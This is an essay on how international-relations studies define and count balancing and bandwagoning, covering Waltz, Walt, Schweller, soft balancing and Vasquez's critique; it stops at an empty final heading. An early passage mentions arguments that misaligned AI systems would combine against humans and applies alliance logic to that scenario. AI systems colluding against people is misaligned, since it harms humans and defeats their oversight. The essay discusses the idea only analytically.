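# How studies count balancing and bandwagoning, and why the counts disagree

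## Balancing, bandwagoning and what it takes to count them

In international relations, balancing means acting against the strongest or most threatening power, usually by allying with others, and bandwagoning means siding with that power. A state that does neither can hide, which means staying out of the conflict through neutrality, withdrawal or inaction. It can also pass the buck, which means leaving another state to stop the danger. Political scientists and historians have tried for decades to establish which response is the usual one, and their answers are hard to reconcile.

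In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt reported that balancing is far more common than bandwagoning. Randall Schweller replied in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994) that bandwagoning is far more widespread than Walt thought, and John Vasquez, in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs* (1997), reads him as claiming that it is more common than balancing. Also in 1994, the historian Paul Schroeder surveyed about three hundred years of European diplomacy and found that balancing was the exception, and that states, especially smaller ones, more often hid from a dangerous power or joined it. In *History vs. Neo-realism* (1995), Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman reject much of his interpretation but accept that he provides evidence that states, in the aggregate, do not balance.

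The disagreement is mostly over what to call states' actions and which of them to count, rather than over what happened. Nobody in the debate doubts that Italy went to war on Germany's side in 1940, or that Austria and Prussia turned on Napoleon in 1813.

Governments have long acted on one answer or the other. In 1635 the count-duke of Olivares, who ran Spanish policy, predicted that the loss of Milan, Flanders or Germany would bring down the rest of the monarchy piece by piece. Dean Acheson told the American cabinet in 1947 that if Greece fell to the Soviet Union, the effects would reach Turkey, Italy, France and the whole of Western Europe. Both men assumed that states tend to side with whoever is winning. If they were right, a great power has reason to defend remote places of little value in themselves. If states usually balance, conquest provokes resistance, and distant interventions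 often backfire by uniting the locals against the intruder. Schweller finds it odd that scholars have traditionally believed in balancing while practitioners have believed in bandwagoning.

The question now also matters in debates about the risks of artificial intelligence, where some writers argue that separate misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would reject, would combine against humans. Some of these writers draw on the history of alliances, and a forecast based on that history can be no more reliable than the count behind it. Others use the same logic of survival that students of world politics apply to states. Which behavior counts as balancing depends on which side is stronger. If humans are the dominant party, AI systems that join forces against them are balancing, and a system that sides with the humans because they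 are strong is bandwagoning. If the AI systems are already stronger, a system that joins them because they are strong is bandwagoning, and one that sides with the humans against them is balancing.

### Waltz's prediction

The modern debate starts from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of structural realism, or neorealism. Realists hold that power and interest shape politics between states, and Waltz's version derives states' behaviour from the structure of the international system. As *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer 2009) explains, Waltz assumes that states are the main actors in an anarchic system and that their primary motive is to survive. Anarchy here means the absence of any authority above states, not chaos. A state under attack has no police to call, and no court can make its neighbours keep their promises.

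Waltz predicts from this that balance-of-power politics will prevail wherever "two, and only two, requirements are met": the order is anarchic, and the units in it wish to survive. Vasquez counts this prediction among the few unambiguous ones in the theory. Waltz refers to "units" and does not mention governments or territory in these requirements, which helps explain why people have applied the reasoning beyond states.

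Waltz argues that in anarchy a state must look after its own security, and can safely pursue profit, tranquillity or power only once its survival is assured. When two coalitions compete for its support, the stronger one offers a better chance of victory, but after the victory nobody remains to protect the junior partners from their leader. Waltz thinks a new member is safer in the weaker coalition and more valued by its partners, so secondary states that are free to choose will join that side. He calls this balancing, and he calls joining the stronger coalition bandwagoning, a term he credits to the political scientist Stephen Van Evera. He grants that states seeking to maximise their power would bandwagon, but he denies that power is their first concern. Schweller disputes Waltz's premise that every state puts security first.

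States should feel the most pressure to balance when the stronger side is a potential hegemon, a state close to being able to dominate all the others in its system. Napoleon's France is the standard example. Walt (1985), in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power*, explained that states risk their own survival if they fail to curb such a power early, and that allying with it means trusting in its "continued benevolence".

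Waltz holds that states may have to fight to restore a balance, so he does not claim that balancing keeps the peace. He also holds that balances tend to form whether or not statesmen aim at them, which makes the theory awkward to test. If a balance can emerge from the conduct of governments that wanted something else, a list of what each government decided is only indirect evidence for or against the theory.

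### From power to threat

Walt kept Waltz's opposition between balancing and bandwagoning but argued that states respond to threat rather than to power alone. He defines balancing as "allying with others against the prevailing threat" and bandwagoning as "alignment with the source of danger". In his account, the threat a state poses depends on its aggregate power, geographic proximity, offensive capability and how aggressive its intentions appear to others. Because power is only one of these factors, a strong state that is far away and shows no aggressive intentions may threaten another state less than a moderately strong neighbour does.

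The change in definition reverses how the states that joined the United States in the Cold War are counted. The American coalition was considerably more capable than the Soviet Union and its allies, so under a strict application of Waltz's definition, the states that joined it were bandwagoning. Walt counts them as balancers because the Soviet Union was the power they feared. He uses the same reasoning to explain why the winning coalitions of the two world wars kept growing well after they outweighed Germany. In *Testing Theories of Alliance Formation* (1988), Walt examined the choices of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan and argued that considering capabilities alone leads to faulty predictions.

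Perceived intentions improve the fit but are harder to measure than power. Historians can estimate the size of an army or an economy without knowing what anyone thought of it, but they have to find perceived intentions in the records of the people who perceived them, and those people often disagreed. Robert Kaufman, one of Walt's critics, argues that Hitler gave ample warning in the 1930s and that the Western democracies were slow to balance, which would count against Walt. Walt answers that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Schweller finds the answer convincing. Even so, whether the case counts for or against Walt depends on when the scholar judges the threat to have become clear, and scholars may be tempted to infer that date from when the democracies responded.

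### Six choices behind every count

To count how often states balance, researchers have to decide which acts qualify, who the target is, whether motive matters, what the unit of analysis and the denominator are, and which period and region to search. They do not always state these decisions, and each one can change the result even when the evidence stays the same.

Scholars must decide which acts count as balancing. An alliance against a dangerous power is the clearest case, but Waltz also includes arms-racing, which he expects where there are only two great powers. A state that only enlarges its army leaves no treaty for a scholar to find. During a crisis in the German Reich in 1785, some of the smallest states lacked the resources to stop Prussia or Austria by force, so they appealed to international law and tried to form a union of their own. A scholar who requires a military alliance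 will find no balancing there, while one who accepts any joint attempt to restrain a stronger neighbour will find some. A third might classify the appeal to law as hiding. Elman and Elman, who discuss the episode, insist that alliances are only one form of balancing, and later writers widened the list considerably.

A study that defines balancing and bandwagoning as responses to threat rather than power can treat the strongest state and the most threatening state as different states, but it must also decide how to classify cases in which neither side is the greater threat. Early in the War of the Spanish Succession, an imperial army under Prince Eugene of Savoy defeated Louis XIV's forces at Chiari, and the Italians went over to the Austrian side. According to the historian whom Schweller quotes, they had no particular love for either dynasty and wanted only to be with the winner. This is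 a pure case of bandwagoning if the measure is power, but it is hard to classify by threat, because the danger to the Italians lay in being on the losing side, whichever side that turned out to be.

Motive causes more trouble than anything else on the list. In his 1985 article, Walt gave two reasons for bandwagoning: a state may hope to divert an attack, or it may want a share of the spoils. His example of the second was Mussolini's declaration of war on France. Schweller objects that Italy's main purpose in 1940 was not protection from Germany, so the example does not fit a theory that treats both balancing and bandwagoning as responses to threats. He counts joining for gain as bandwagoning whether or not the joiner has anything to fear, which is largely why he finds so much more of it. Asking about motives does not always settle a case. When Stalin signed his pact with Hitler in 1939, he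 may have been appeasing Germany to divert an attack, or leaving France and Britain to stop Germany. Schweller regards the two as virtually indistinguishable.

Counts also depend on the unit of analysis, which may be a treaty, a state's decision, a pair of states in one year, or a whole coalition. In 1813 Prussia and Austria joined Britain and Russia in the coalition that defeated Napoleon, and a scholar who counts coalitions can record that as one clear instance of balancing. A scholar who counts decisions has to include earlier events. Bavaria, Baden, Hesse-Darmstadt and Württemberg had all joined Napoleon by 1806 and gained territory for it. Tsar Alexander I joined him in 1807, after losing the battle of Friedland, with the promise of more land. That makes five decisions to bandwagon before the coalition of 1813, and Russia counts as both a bandwagoner and a balancer. Someone counting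 treaties would record Bavaria twice, for its alliance with France in 1805 and for the Confederation of the Rhine a year later.

Waltz's theory is better suited to counts of coalitions than to counts of individual states' decisions. Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, point to a tension between the theory, which concerns properties of the international system such as the recurrent formation of balances, and its application to the policies of particular states. A series of decisions to bandwagon may count against Walt's theory, but Waltz could still reply that a balance formed in the end.

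A frequency also needs a denominator, which is the number of cases in which the response could have occurred. Suppose that ten states face a rising power, and that three ally against it, one joins it and six stay out. The three that balanced are 75% of the states that took sides but only 30% of all ten. States that stay out are easy to overlook because inaction seldom leaves a document. Louis XIV's preparations for his 1672 war on the Dutch are unusually well documented. Charles II of England agreed to join the attack in return for £225,000 a year and territory around the Scheldt estuary, Sweden came over to the French side, and the Austrian emperor Leopold I signed an agreement to remain neutral. A list of the powers that took sides leaves Leopold out. If a scholar counts only states under a significant external threat, England may not qualify either, because Charles joined in response to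 an offer of money and territory.

Walt counts only threatened states, and Schweller's main complaint is that this biases the result. It leaves out unthreatened states and the predatory states that threaten others, so the result describes how threatened states respond but is weak evidence about alliances in general. I think few would dispute the narrower finding, and Schweller himself concedes that no critic had matched Walt's survey of the Middle East and Southwest Asia.

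The counts also depend on the period and region studied. By 1941 Hitler had at one time or another secured pacts with Poland, Romania, Italy, Hungary, Japan and the Soviet Union, and Germany dominated Europe. A scholar who stops counting in that year will find bandwagoning nearly everywhere, while one who continues to 1945 will find a coalition far larger than it needed to be, along with several governments that had sided with Germany and changed course as the war turned. The title of *Long-term Bandwagoning and Short-term Balancing* (2001), an article on the behaviour of coalitions, reflects the same dependence on time span. Walt's main survey covers the Middle East from 1955 to 1979, and Vasquez points out that it does not show whether the great powers of modern Europe also balanced against threat rather than power. The Middle East was also unusual in those years because, according to Schweller,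 every state that Walt examined there faced an external threat the whole time.

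## How the meaning of balancing widened

Walt defines a balancer as a state that has allies and faces a threat, and a bandwagoner as a state that gives way to a threat. Nearly every later definition relaxes one of these conditions. Some writers wanted to capture behaviour they thought Walt had missed, while others needed to explain a failed prediction. The political scientist Robert Jervis (2019) recalls that many scholars expected other states to balance against the United States once it had no rival superpower, and that many observers expected nearby states to form a coalition in response to China's rise. Neither prediction came true, and scholars began to wonder whether balance-of-power theory was obsolete or even wrong. By then, Vasquez had already taken earlier revisions as signs of a failing theory. Each new definition changes how some states are counted.

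In *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970), Giovanni Sartori warned against conceptual stretching, which is applying a term to cases that lack one of its defining attributes while keeping the conclusions that depended on that attribute. A term with fewer defining attributes covers more cases, as "vehicle" covers more objects than "bus". A scholar can therefore widen a term by openly dropping an attribute, but must then give up the conclusions that relied on it. In its older use, balancing implied military means and a dangerous opponent. A writer who drops the military means stretches the concept only if he or she still infers that a military counterweight is on its way.

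### Rearmament and enemies at home

Walt's phrase "allying with others" leaves out a state that meets a danger by enlarging its own army. Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, use the standard distinction between internal balancing, in which states build up their own capabilities, and external balancing, in which they pool capabilities through alliances. T. V. Paul, in *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy* (2005), calls the two together "hard balancing". Sartori would have little objection to this wider meaning, because it keeps the military means and the dangerous opponent. Under it, a state that rearms alone is counted as balancing instead of as doing nothing.

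The fuller definition makes coding harder. An alliance treaty has partners and usually a stated purpose, while armies grow for many reasons, some of them domestic. A scholar who records every rise in military spending as internal balancing will find it everywhere, and one who requires a link to a particular rival must again infer motives. Scholars using this definition can still find a clear absence of balancing. Paul notes that the United States accounted for more than 47% of the world's military spending in 2004–05, and that China, France, Germany, India and Russia had neither raised their own spending significantly nor formed a military coalition. On his reading, these powers had mostly given up both kinds of hard balancing against the strongest state.

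In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), Christopher Layne describes a category that would change that result, "economic prebalancing", in which a state avoids a premature arms race and first closes the economic and technological gap with the leader so that it can arm later. He puts China in this category. But a state with no such plan would also want a larger economy and better technology, and its growth figures would look the same.

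Steven David widened the other half of Walt's definition, the threat. The ruler of a fragile state may fear a rebellion more than any foreign army, and may side with a hostile power to survive it. David calls this omnibalancing. According to Schweller, David applies it to Egypt's realignment with the United States and Ethiopia's with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and denies that either was bandwagoning, since neither government was appeasing its main enemy. By this reasoning, the two cases no longer count as bandwagoning. They count as balancing only if a study includes responses to domestic enemies, which a study of how states respond to a rising foreign power does not.

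### Bandwagoning for gain

Walt later described bandwagoning as "an accommodation to pressure" in which the weaker state makes the larger concessions. For Stephen Van Evera, to bandwagon is "to give in to threats". Schweller objects that in ordinary speech the word means willingly joining a side because it seems to be winning. Yielding under coercion, he argues, is already called capitulation.

Schweller defines balancing and bandwagoning by what a state wants. A state balances to preserve itself, and it usually bandwagons for "self-extension: to obtain values coveted". His definitions therefore do not make the two opposites, whereas Waltz and Walt did. A state that joins an aggressor for profit benefits from other states' attacks, much as a buck-passer benefits from other states' defence. Schweller therefore treats buck-passing as the real opposite of bandwagoning for profit, which he calls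 "predatory buck-passing".

The redefinition counts unthreatened states that join a side as bandwagoners, and it also stops counting some states as balancers. Schweller calls joining a rising aggressor for a share of the spoils "jackal bandwagoning". He calls joining a winner once the outcome is settled "piling on", whether the motive is spoils or fear of the victors. He classes the coalition against Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War as piling on. But Iraq had just seized Kuwait, so a scholar using Walt's definition could as easily count Iraq's Arab neighbours as balancers against the prevailing threat.

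Some of his other types stretch the term in Sartori's sense. "Wave of the future" bandwagoning includes the less-developed countries that adopted communism because they thought it would prevail, and those that later abandoned it for liberal democracy. He even applies the idea to the Arab governments that reportedly sought agreements with Israel after its 1993 accord with the Palestine Liberation Organization. A state that copies a successful policy has not necessarily joined another state, so such cases are weak evidence about how states choose sides in a conflict.

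Schweller defines a state's interest as *x* − *y*, where *x* is what it will sacrifice to increase what it values and *y* is what it will sacrifice to defend what it already has. A state is satisfied with the status quo if the result is negative, and revisionist, meaning that it wants to change the existing order in its favour, if the result is positive. Strong satisfied states ("lions") balance or pass the buck. Weak states that will sacrifice little for either purpose ("lambs") appease, stay at a distance or follow the trend. Revisionist states with limited aims ("jackals") bandwagon, but those with unlimited aims ("wolves") cannot, because they are the states that others bandwagon with.

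If Schweller is right, the share of balancers in a sample depends heavily on how many satisfied states the scholar included. Eric Labs, for example, reported that bandwagoning ranked last among the choices of small states, but Schweller points out that Labs left out joining for spoils and looked only at small states that wanted to keep what they had. A weakness of Schweller's own scheme is that *x* and *y* are hard to observe before a state acts, and a scholar who infers a state's appetite from the side it joined will confirm the theory every time.

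### Staying out and passing the buck

Scholars have several terms for taking neither side. Schroeder calls it "hiding" and John Arquilla calls it "bystanding". Schweller uses "distancing" for a weak state that keeps away from more directly threatened states, hoping that the aggressor will exhaust itself or lose interest in expanding before it reaches the weak state. These terms cover much the same conduct. Buck-passing can look identical from outside, and differs only in that the state expects another state to act.

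In a tally of decisions, a buck-passer (a state that leaves balancing to others) counts as failing to balance, even if another state takes on the task and a balance eventually forms. The buck-passer may later be counted as balancing if it finds that no other state will act and does so itself.

Paul blurs the boundary further by writing that second-ranking powers were taking steps "including bandwagoning, buck-passing, and free-riding" both to constrain American power and to protect their own security and influence. If a state can join a power in order to constrain it, researchers can't tell bandwagoners from balancers by observing which side they choose.

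### Soft balancing and its critics

The meaning of balancing widened most as a result of the dispute over Iraq. In the months before the American-led invasion in March 2003, France, Germany, Russia and China refused to authorise it at the United Nations. None of them formed an alliance against the United States or threatened to fight, but Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, saw the early stages of balancing in their conduct. He defined soft balancing as the use of international institutions, economic statecraft and diplomatic arrangements to "delay, frustrate, and undermine" American policies without directly challenging American military superiority. Paul emphasised limited diplomatic coalitions, especially at the United Nations, whose members implicitly threatened to turn them into something stronger if the United States went beyond its stated goals.

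The case for soft balancing begins with the danger of opposing a superpower openly. States that face a rising power may still be able to combine before it pulls ahead. When one superpower is already far ahead, an open alliance may provoke it without being strong enough to stop it. Paul describes soft balancing as occurring under three conditions: the leading state's behaviour causes growing concern but does not yet seriously threaten the sovereignty of the second-ranking powers; that state supplies economic and security benefits that nobody else could replace; and it cannot easily retaliate because the opposition is not overt or not military. He thinks nuclear weapons have also made hard balancing less necessary, since even a small arsenal protects its owner from conquest.

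Such obstruction can have material effects. An intervening power usually wants other countries to send troops for the occupation that follows, and many governments will not send them without UN Security Council approval. A state with a veto can therefore make an intervention harder to carry out even if it cannot prevent it. Paul argues that this happened in Iraq, where the lack of approval led many potential allies to withhold troops.

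In *Alliances in a Unipolar World* (2008), Walt accepted the concept of soft balancing and expected lesser powers to use it against the single superpower. He thought hard balancing was unlikely unless the superpower began a major effort to expand. He still expected bandwagoning to be rare. He thought many weak states would ally with the superpower, but would do so to use its strength against local enemies. By Waltz's measure, many of those states would be bandwagoning.

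Brooks and Wohlforth ask whether American power is the reason other governments obstruct Washington. They argue that an action counts as soft balancing only if the state would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. Otherwise, in their view, the phrase becomes "a portentous-sounding term" for ordinary bargaining. They name four rival explanations that advocates of soft balancing had neglected: economic interest, regional security concerns, disagreement over a particular policy, and domestic politics. They then compare these with soft balancing in the four cases that its advocates cited most: Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme, Russia's partnerships with China and India, European military coordination, and opposition to the Iraq war. They find no empirical support for the soft-balancing explanation in any of the four cases.

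Lieber and Alexander (2005), in *Waiting for Balancing*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at threat. They argue that American strategy endangered only a few regimes and terrorist groups. Most other countries either shared America's aims in the war on terrorism or had no direct stake in the conflict, so there was no reason to expect them to balance. In their view, much of what others called soft balancing was the kind of diplomatic friction that states had always had. This argument reduces both the number of cases counted as balancing and the number of states that could be expected to balance. If France was not under threat in 2003, then by Walt's rule it should be left out of the sample rather than counted as a state that failed to balance.

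Paul's account of the Kosovo crisis of 1999, which was not among the four cases, shows how hard it is to tell whether a state is balancing. Russia and China kept the UN from approving NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia but could not stop the campaign itself. Russia then suspended its participation in its main agreement with NATO, withdrew its military mission from Brussels and held joint exercises with Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Tajikistan. This looks like more than friction, but the motives Paul reports include fear that Kosovo would encourage separatists in Chechnya, concern for Serbia's Orthodox population, and President Yeltsin's standing at home, all of which fit the rival explanations. He also reports alarm that NATO would now use force outside its members' territory without UN consent, which does concern American power. To apply Brooks and Wohlforth's test, a historian would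 have to know what Russia would have done if the United States had been weaker. The test also separates motives that may be connected, since NATO's action worried Russia about its own region partly because NATO was strong enough to repeat it there.

Supporters have since looked for soft balancing in other periods. Friedman and Long (2015), in *Soft Balancing in the Americas*, find it in the efforts of Latin American states between 1898 and 1936 to end frequent American interventions by establishing international norms against them. A scholar who counts only military alliances would record no balancing by most of those states. The finding refutes the idea that soft balancing needs a world with one superpower, but Lieber and Alexander could also cite it, since they say that weaker states have long behaved this way and that the behaviour needs no new name.

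Paul, He and Wivel (2025), in *Soft balancing in the regions*, make the most recent attempt to tighten the term. They grant that the first generation of writers defined it too loosely, and that even its users have not settled what it excludes. They reject the charge that soft balancing is just friction under a new name, and they count institutional restraints, diplomacy and economic sanctions only if states use them deliberately and consistently, over time, to constrain and delegitimise a threatening power's aggressive behaviour. This excludes sanctions that a strong state imposes on a weak one as punishment. They also quote Paul's 2018 definition, which covers only institutions, informal diplomatic ententes and sanctions. An earlier version, which Brooks and Wohlforth quote, included limited arms buildups and ad hoc military exercises, so it could cover Russia's exercises of 1999, which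 the 2018 definition excludes.

Scholars apply the term "soft balancing" more loosely than the criterion allows. In the collection of articles that Paul and colleagues introduce, one contributor treats the rules by which members of the European Union bind each other as soft balancing, although no member need be a threatening power. Another counts "cheap-talk" diplomacy among the techniques of the central Asian states, and describes great powers as using soft balancing to establish or maintain spheres of influence, which is close to the behaviour that balancing was supposed to resist. The editors also defend the concept by arguing that without it a sizeable proportion of states' balancing efforts after the Cold War would remain unaccounted for, but this assumes that those efforts were balancing, which the critics dispute.

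Pape's forecast that soft measures could prepare the way for hard ones is easier to check, in principle. Paul and colleagues' best illustration concerns Russia, not the United States. Western governments combined soft and hard measures after the annexation of Crimea in 2014, and hard balancing became dominant after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. This case is a poor test of the forecast because the invasion alone is enough to explain the change.

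### Leash-slipping and hedging

Layne agrees that balancing against the United States had taken new forms, but the form he adds, "leash-slipping", is still military. States engaged in it do not expect the dominant power to invade, but they build up their armed forces to maximise their ability to conduct "an independent foreign policy". They want to stop depending on the dominant power and to have insurance in case it becomes less benign. If enough of them succeeded, new centres of power would form and the dominance of the United States would end.

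All three of his cases are allies of the United States. Between 1945 and 1948 Britain tried to make itself a third force beside the two superpowers, drawing on its empire and on Western Europe. Clement Attlee, then prime minister, later explained the decision to build an atomic bomb by saying, "We had to hold up our position vis-à-vis the Americans." The third-force plan failed, mainly because Britain lacked the military and economic strength. In the 1960s Charles de Gaulle pursued an independent French nuclear force and a West European defence policy with Germany at its centre, until the Kennedy administration forced West Germany to choose between France and the United States. The last case is the European Union's defence policy, including its decision in 2000 to create a rapid reaction force of 60,000 troops. The American defence secretary, William Cohen, warned that an independent European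 capability would make NATO a "relic of the past".

America's Cold War partners already fall into different categories under Waltz's definition and Walt's. With leash-slipping, they can also be classed as balancers against the United States. Layne himself uses more than one category. In a footnote, he describes West European governments just after the Second World War as bandwagoning with the United States to get economic aid that would strengthen them at home, though Britain was trying to slip the leash in the same years.

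Layne and his opponents also use some of the same cases. Brooks and Wohlforth cite de Gaulle's withdrawal from NATO's military command, along with French purchases of American gold, as proof that allies can defy Washington without becoming its geopolitical rivals. Layne sees de Gaulle's defence policy in the same decade as a clear attempt to counterbalance American dominance. The two sides disagree just as directly about the European Union's defence plans. Robert Art, whose words Layne borrows to explain leash-slipping, titled his own chapter "Europe Hedges Its Security Bets".

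Hedging usually means combining cooperation with a strong power and precautions against it, so that the state need not commit itself until it knows more about that power's intentions. It does not fit neatly into a count with only two categories, balancing and bandwagoning. A coder can give hedging its own category, code each of a state's acts separately, or decide whether the cooperation or the precautions matter more. Paul and colleagues report a study of the Philippines under President Duterte, between 2016 and 2022, that does the last of these. Duterte hedged on the alliance with the United States, built a security partnership with Japan, and pressed for a code of conduct between China and its Southeast Asian neighbours. The study classifies all of this as soft balancing against China. A scholar who put more weight on the looser American alliance could classify it as a step towards bandwagoning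 with China.

### Nexon's separation of theory and behaviour

Much of the debate over soft balancing rests on the assumption that evidence of balancing supports balance-of-power theory. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review of four books on the subject, Daniel Nexon argues for separating three kinds of theory. Balance-of-power theory holds that international systems tend towards equilibrium because states resist concentrations of power. A theory of power balances explains why power is evenly or unevenly distributed, whatever the cause; for example, a balance might arise because a would-be conqueror went bankrupt. A theory of balancing explains when and why states try to counter one another, and need not predict that they succeed or that an equilibrium follows.

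Once a scholar has made the separation, many objections to a wide definition weaken. Someone studying behaviour can count vetoes and sanctions along with alliances, as long as nobody treats the total as evidence that a counterweight to the leading power is forming. This is close to what Sartori asks for. But the separation also removes the reason soft balancing seemed important to its first advocates, who offered it as a warning of harder resistance to come. Brooks and Wohlforth insist on the link to the theory because without it they see only a new name for old disputes.

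Nexon does not think the wider definition rescues balance-of-power theory. In his view, the evidence against the theory is mounting however broadly scholars define balancing. He also advises against the words "hard" and "soft". In a later blog post, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, he regretted not having worked out a full typology of the behaviour that scholars "mistakenly call" soft balancing. Such a typology would be more useful for counting than another general definition, because a reader could add up whichever types a given theory requires.

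### One set of states, five results

An invented example can show the effect of the definitions apart from any dispute about history. Ten states face a rising power. Three sign defence pacts against it, two rearm alone, and one obstructs it only through diplomacy. Two stay neutral. One joins the rising power under threat, and another joins it without being threatened, to gain territory.

| Acts that count as balancing | Acts that count as bandwagoning | States in the denominator | Share balancing |
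|---|---|---|---|
| Defence pacts | Joining under threat (Walt) | Balancers and bandwagoners | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Defence pacts and rearmament | Joining under threat (Walt) | Balancers and bandwagoners | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Defence pacts, rearmament and diplomatic obstruction | Joining under threat (Walt) | Balancers and bandwagoners | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Defence pacts | Joining under threat or for gain (Schweller) | Balancers and bandwagoners | 3 of 5 (60%) |
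| Defence pacts | Either kind of joining | All ten states | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Widening the definition of balancing raises the share by only eleven percentage points in the first three rows, because each new balancer is added to the denominator as well as the numerator. With all ten states in the denominator, the same change doubles the share, from 30% to 60%.

The fourth row depends on a generous reading of Schweller. If coerced joining is capitulation, as he argues, the state that joined under threat drops out of the count and the result is 3 of 4, or 75%. He does not apply this rule consistently, since elsewhere in the same article he writes that Napoleon coerced several countries into bandwagoning. The classification of the two neutral states is also uncertain. One of the studies that Paul and colleagues cite treats "strategic non-cooperation", the deliberate withholding of help, as a form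 of soft balancing. If the two neutrals withheld help on purpose, the third row becomes 8 of 9, or 89%.

A scholar might also accept all the wider definitions at once, counting pacts, rearmament and obstruction as balancing and both kinds of joining as bandwagoning. Balancing then accounts for 6 of 8 states, which is again 75%. That scholar and one who follows Walt's narrow definitions would publish the same percentage but disagree about how to classify four of the ten states.

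## Vasquez's charge of a degenerating research program, and the replies

A scholar can change the share of states counted as balancing by changing a definition. Vasquez believed realists had been protecting their theory in this way since Waltz, though none had set out to. The *American Political Science Review* published his argument in December 1997, with replies from the people he criticised. Vasquez examined the revisions of Waltz's theory that admirers cited as proof of realism's fertility, and concluded that they mainly made realism harder to refute.

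Vasquez chose the research on balancing because balancing is central to realism and many scholars had worked on it. Waltz had written that if there is any distinctively political theory of international politics, "balance-of-power theory is it". Vasquez reasoned that a failure in this research had to reflect badly, to some degree, on realism as a whole.

### Lakatos's test

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientists cannot prove a general theory but can refute one by finding facts that contradict it. Imre Lakatos replied in 1970 that theorists can always save a theory, either by adding an auxiliary hypothesis (an extra assumption that accounts for the contradictory fact) or by reinterpreting the theory's terms. He therefore proposed judging a series of related theories instead of a single one. Such a series, which he called a research program, has a "hard core" of assumptions that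 its followers do not question and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when facts contradict the theory.

Lakatos allowed such adjustments on two conditions. The revised theory must predict some "novel, hitherto unexpected fact", and at least some of its new predictions must turn out to be true. A revision that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other is degenerating.

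Astronomy has an example of each outcome. Urbain Le Verrier twice reconciled Newton's theory of gravity with an irregular orbit by predicting an unknown planet. In 1846 he did this for Uranus, and astronomers found Neptune close to the position he had calculated. In 1859 he did the same for Mercury, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed.

Vasquez adds that the evidence that prompted a revision cannot also test it, because the theorist already knew how that test would come out. To make Lakatos's standard usable, he lists four indicators of degeneration:

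- The revision mainly introduces new concepts, or reformulates old ones, to explain away contrary evidence.
- It points to no new facts beyond that evidence.
- It has no new propositions that have passed a test.
- After several such revisions, the family of theories contains contradictory hypotheses, so that at least one of them is likely to pass whatever test researchers run.

Vasquez regards the contradictions as the most important sign of degeneration. His example is a family of theories in which one predicts war when one side is much stronger and another predicts war when the sides are roughly equal. He likens this to the bet "Heads, I win; tails, you lose."

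Vasquez does not claim that the indicators can prove degeneration. Scholars have to decide where to place their "research bets", and some will tolerate more risk than others.

### The charge against each revision

Walt reported that states balance against threat rather than power, and he described his theory as a refinement of Waltz's balance-of-power theory. Vasquez thinks it contradicts Waltz's theory. In the world Waltz describes, nobody can know when a strong power will use its strength, so a state must guard against anyone able to harm it. That makes power itself the main source of threat. If states can fear a weaker power more than a stronger one, Vasquez argues, something may be wrong with Waltz's reasoning.

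Vasquez finds all four indicators in Walt's work. He argues that Walt introduced balance of threat along with the findings it explained, and that the concept pointed to no other facts. It therefore added no empirical content to Waltz's theory and only turned contrary evidence into support. Once realists accepted it as a refinement, they could cite balancing against either power or threat as evidence for realism, and fewer possible findings could count against it.

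Vasquez then asks what realists would do if someone found bandwagoning to be more common than balancing, which both Waltz and Walt had denied. They could admit a failure or build another version of realism on the finding, and he thinks Schweller did the latter. Schweller presented his balance of interests theory as even more realist than Waltz's, because it returned to the older assumption that states strive for power and expansion. Vasquez considers it a new label for contrary evidence that tells scholars nothing new, since they hardly needed a theory to learn that ambitious states seize opportunities. He adds that earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau would have seen widespread bandwagoning as imprudent policy rather than normal conduct.

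Vasquez also cites research that explains bandwagoning without realism. Deborah Larson found that states with similar international positions and capabilities behaved differently. She argued that some governments bandwagon to preserve their rule at home. If she is right, a high rate of bandwagoning may reflect domestic politics more than anarchy.

Christensen and Snyder had started from a gap in Waltz's theory. They argued that it predicts only that states tend towards one of two opposite errors, buck-passing or chain-ganging, when there are three or more great powers (multipolarity). In chain-ganging, states commit themselves unconditionally to reckless allies because they believe the balance depends on those allies' survival. Their example of chain-ganging is the alliances that led to the First World War, and their example of buck-passing is Europe in the 1930s.

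To predict which error states will make, they drew on Jervis's work and added leaders' beliefs about whether attackers or defenders have the military advantage. Leaders who think attackers have the advantage fear that an ally will collapse before help arrives, so they commit themselves to it in advance. Leaders who think defenders have the advantage expect the ally to hold out, so they leave the fighting to it.

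Vasquez reads this as an admission that states failed to balance in the 1930s, even though the system was anarchic and its members wanted to survive, the only conditions Waltz sets for balancing. In a system with two great powers, each balances mainly by arming because there is no third to ally with. So if states in a multipolar system pass the buck or form chain gangs, Vasquez cannot see when the classic balancing alliance would occur.

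Vasquez also doubts the coding. Britain and France may have been passing the buck in the late 1930s, but they may just have been slow, or appeasing Germany because of what they had learned from the previous war. British opinion moved towards committing to war after Hitler took Prague in March 1939, months before the fighting began. In 1914, the cabinet was split until Germany violated Belgian neutrality. Britain therefore hesitated more in the period coded as chain-ganging than in the one coded as buck-passing. Christensen and Snyder had already called Britain in 1914 an outlier.

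Vasquez's central complaint concerns what happens when realists treat all these theories as one body of work:

| What a researcher finds | Version of realism that the finding supports |
|---|---|
| States oppose the strongest power | Waltz's balance of power |
| States oppose the most threatening power, whether or not it is the strongest | Walt's balance of threat |
| States join the stronger side for gain | Schweller's balance of interests |
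| States fail to balance and leave the task to others | Christensen and Snyder's buck-passing |
| States follow reckless allies into war | Christensen and Snyder's chain-ganging |

Vasquez asks what result would lead realists to say that realism had failed. He takes the Elmans' earlier answer to Schroeder as a frank statement of the problem, since they had accepted that hiding and bandwagoning, like balancing, were compatible with neorealism. He does not accuse anyone of bad scholarship. Each author had found a puzzle and worked on it as the discipline teaches, and the degeneration appears only when readers consider the results together.

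### The replies in the same issue

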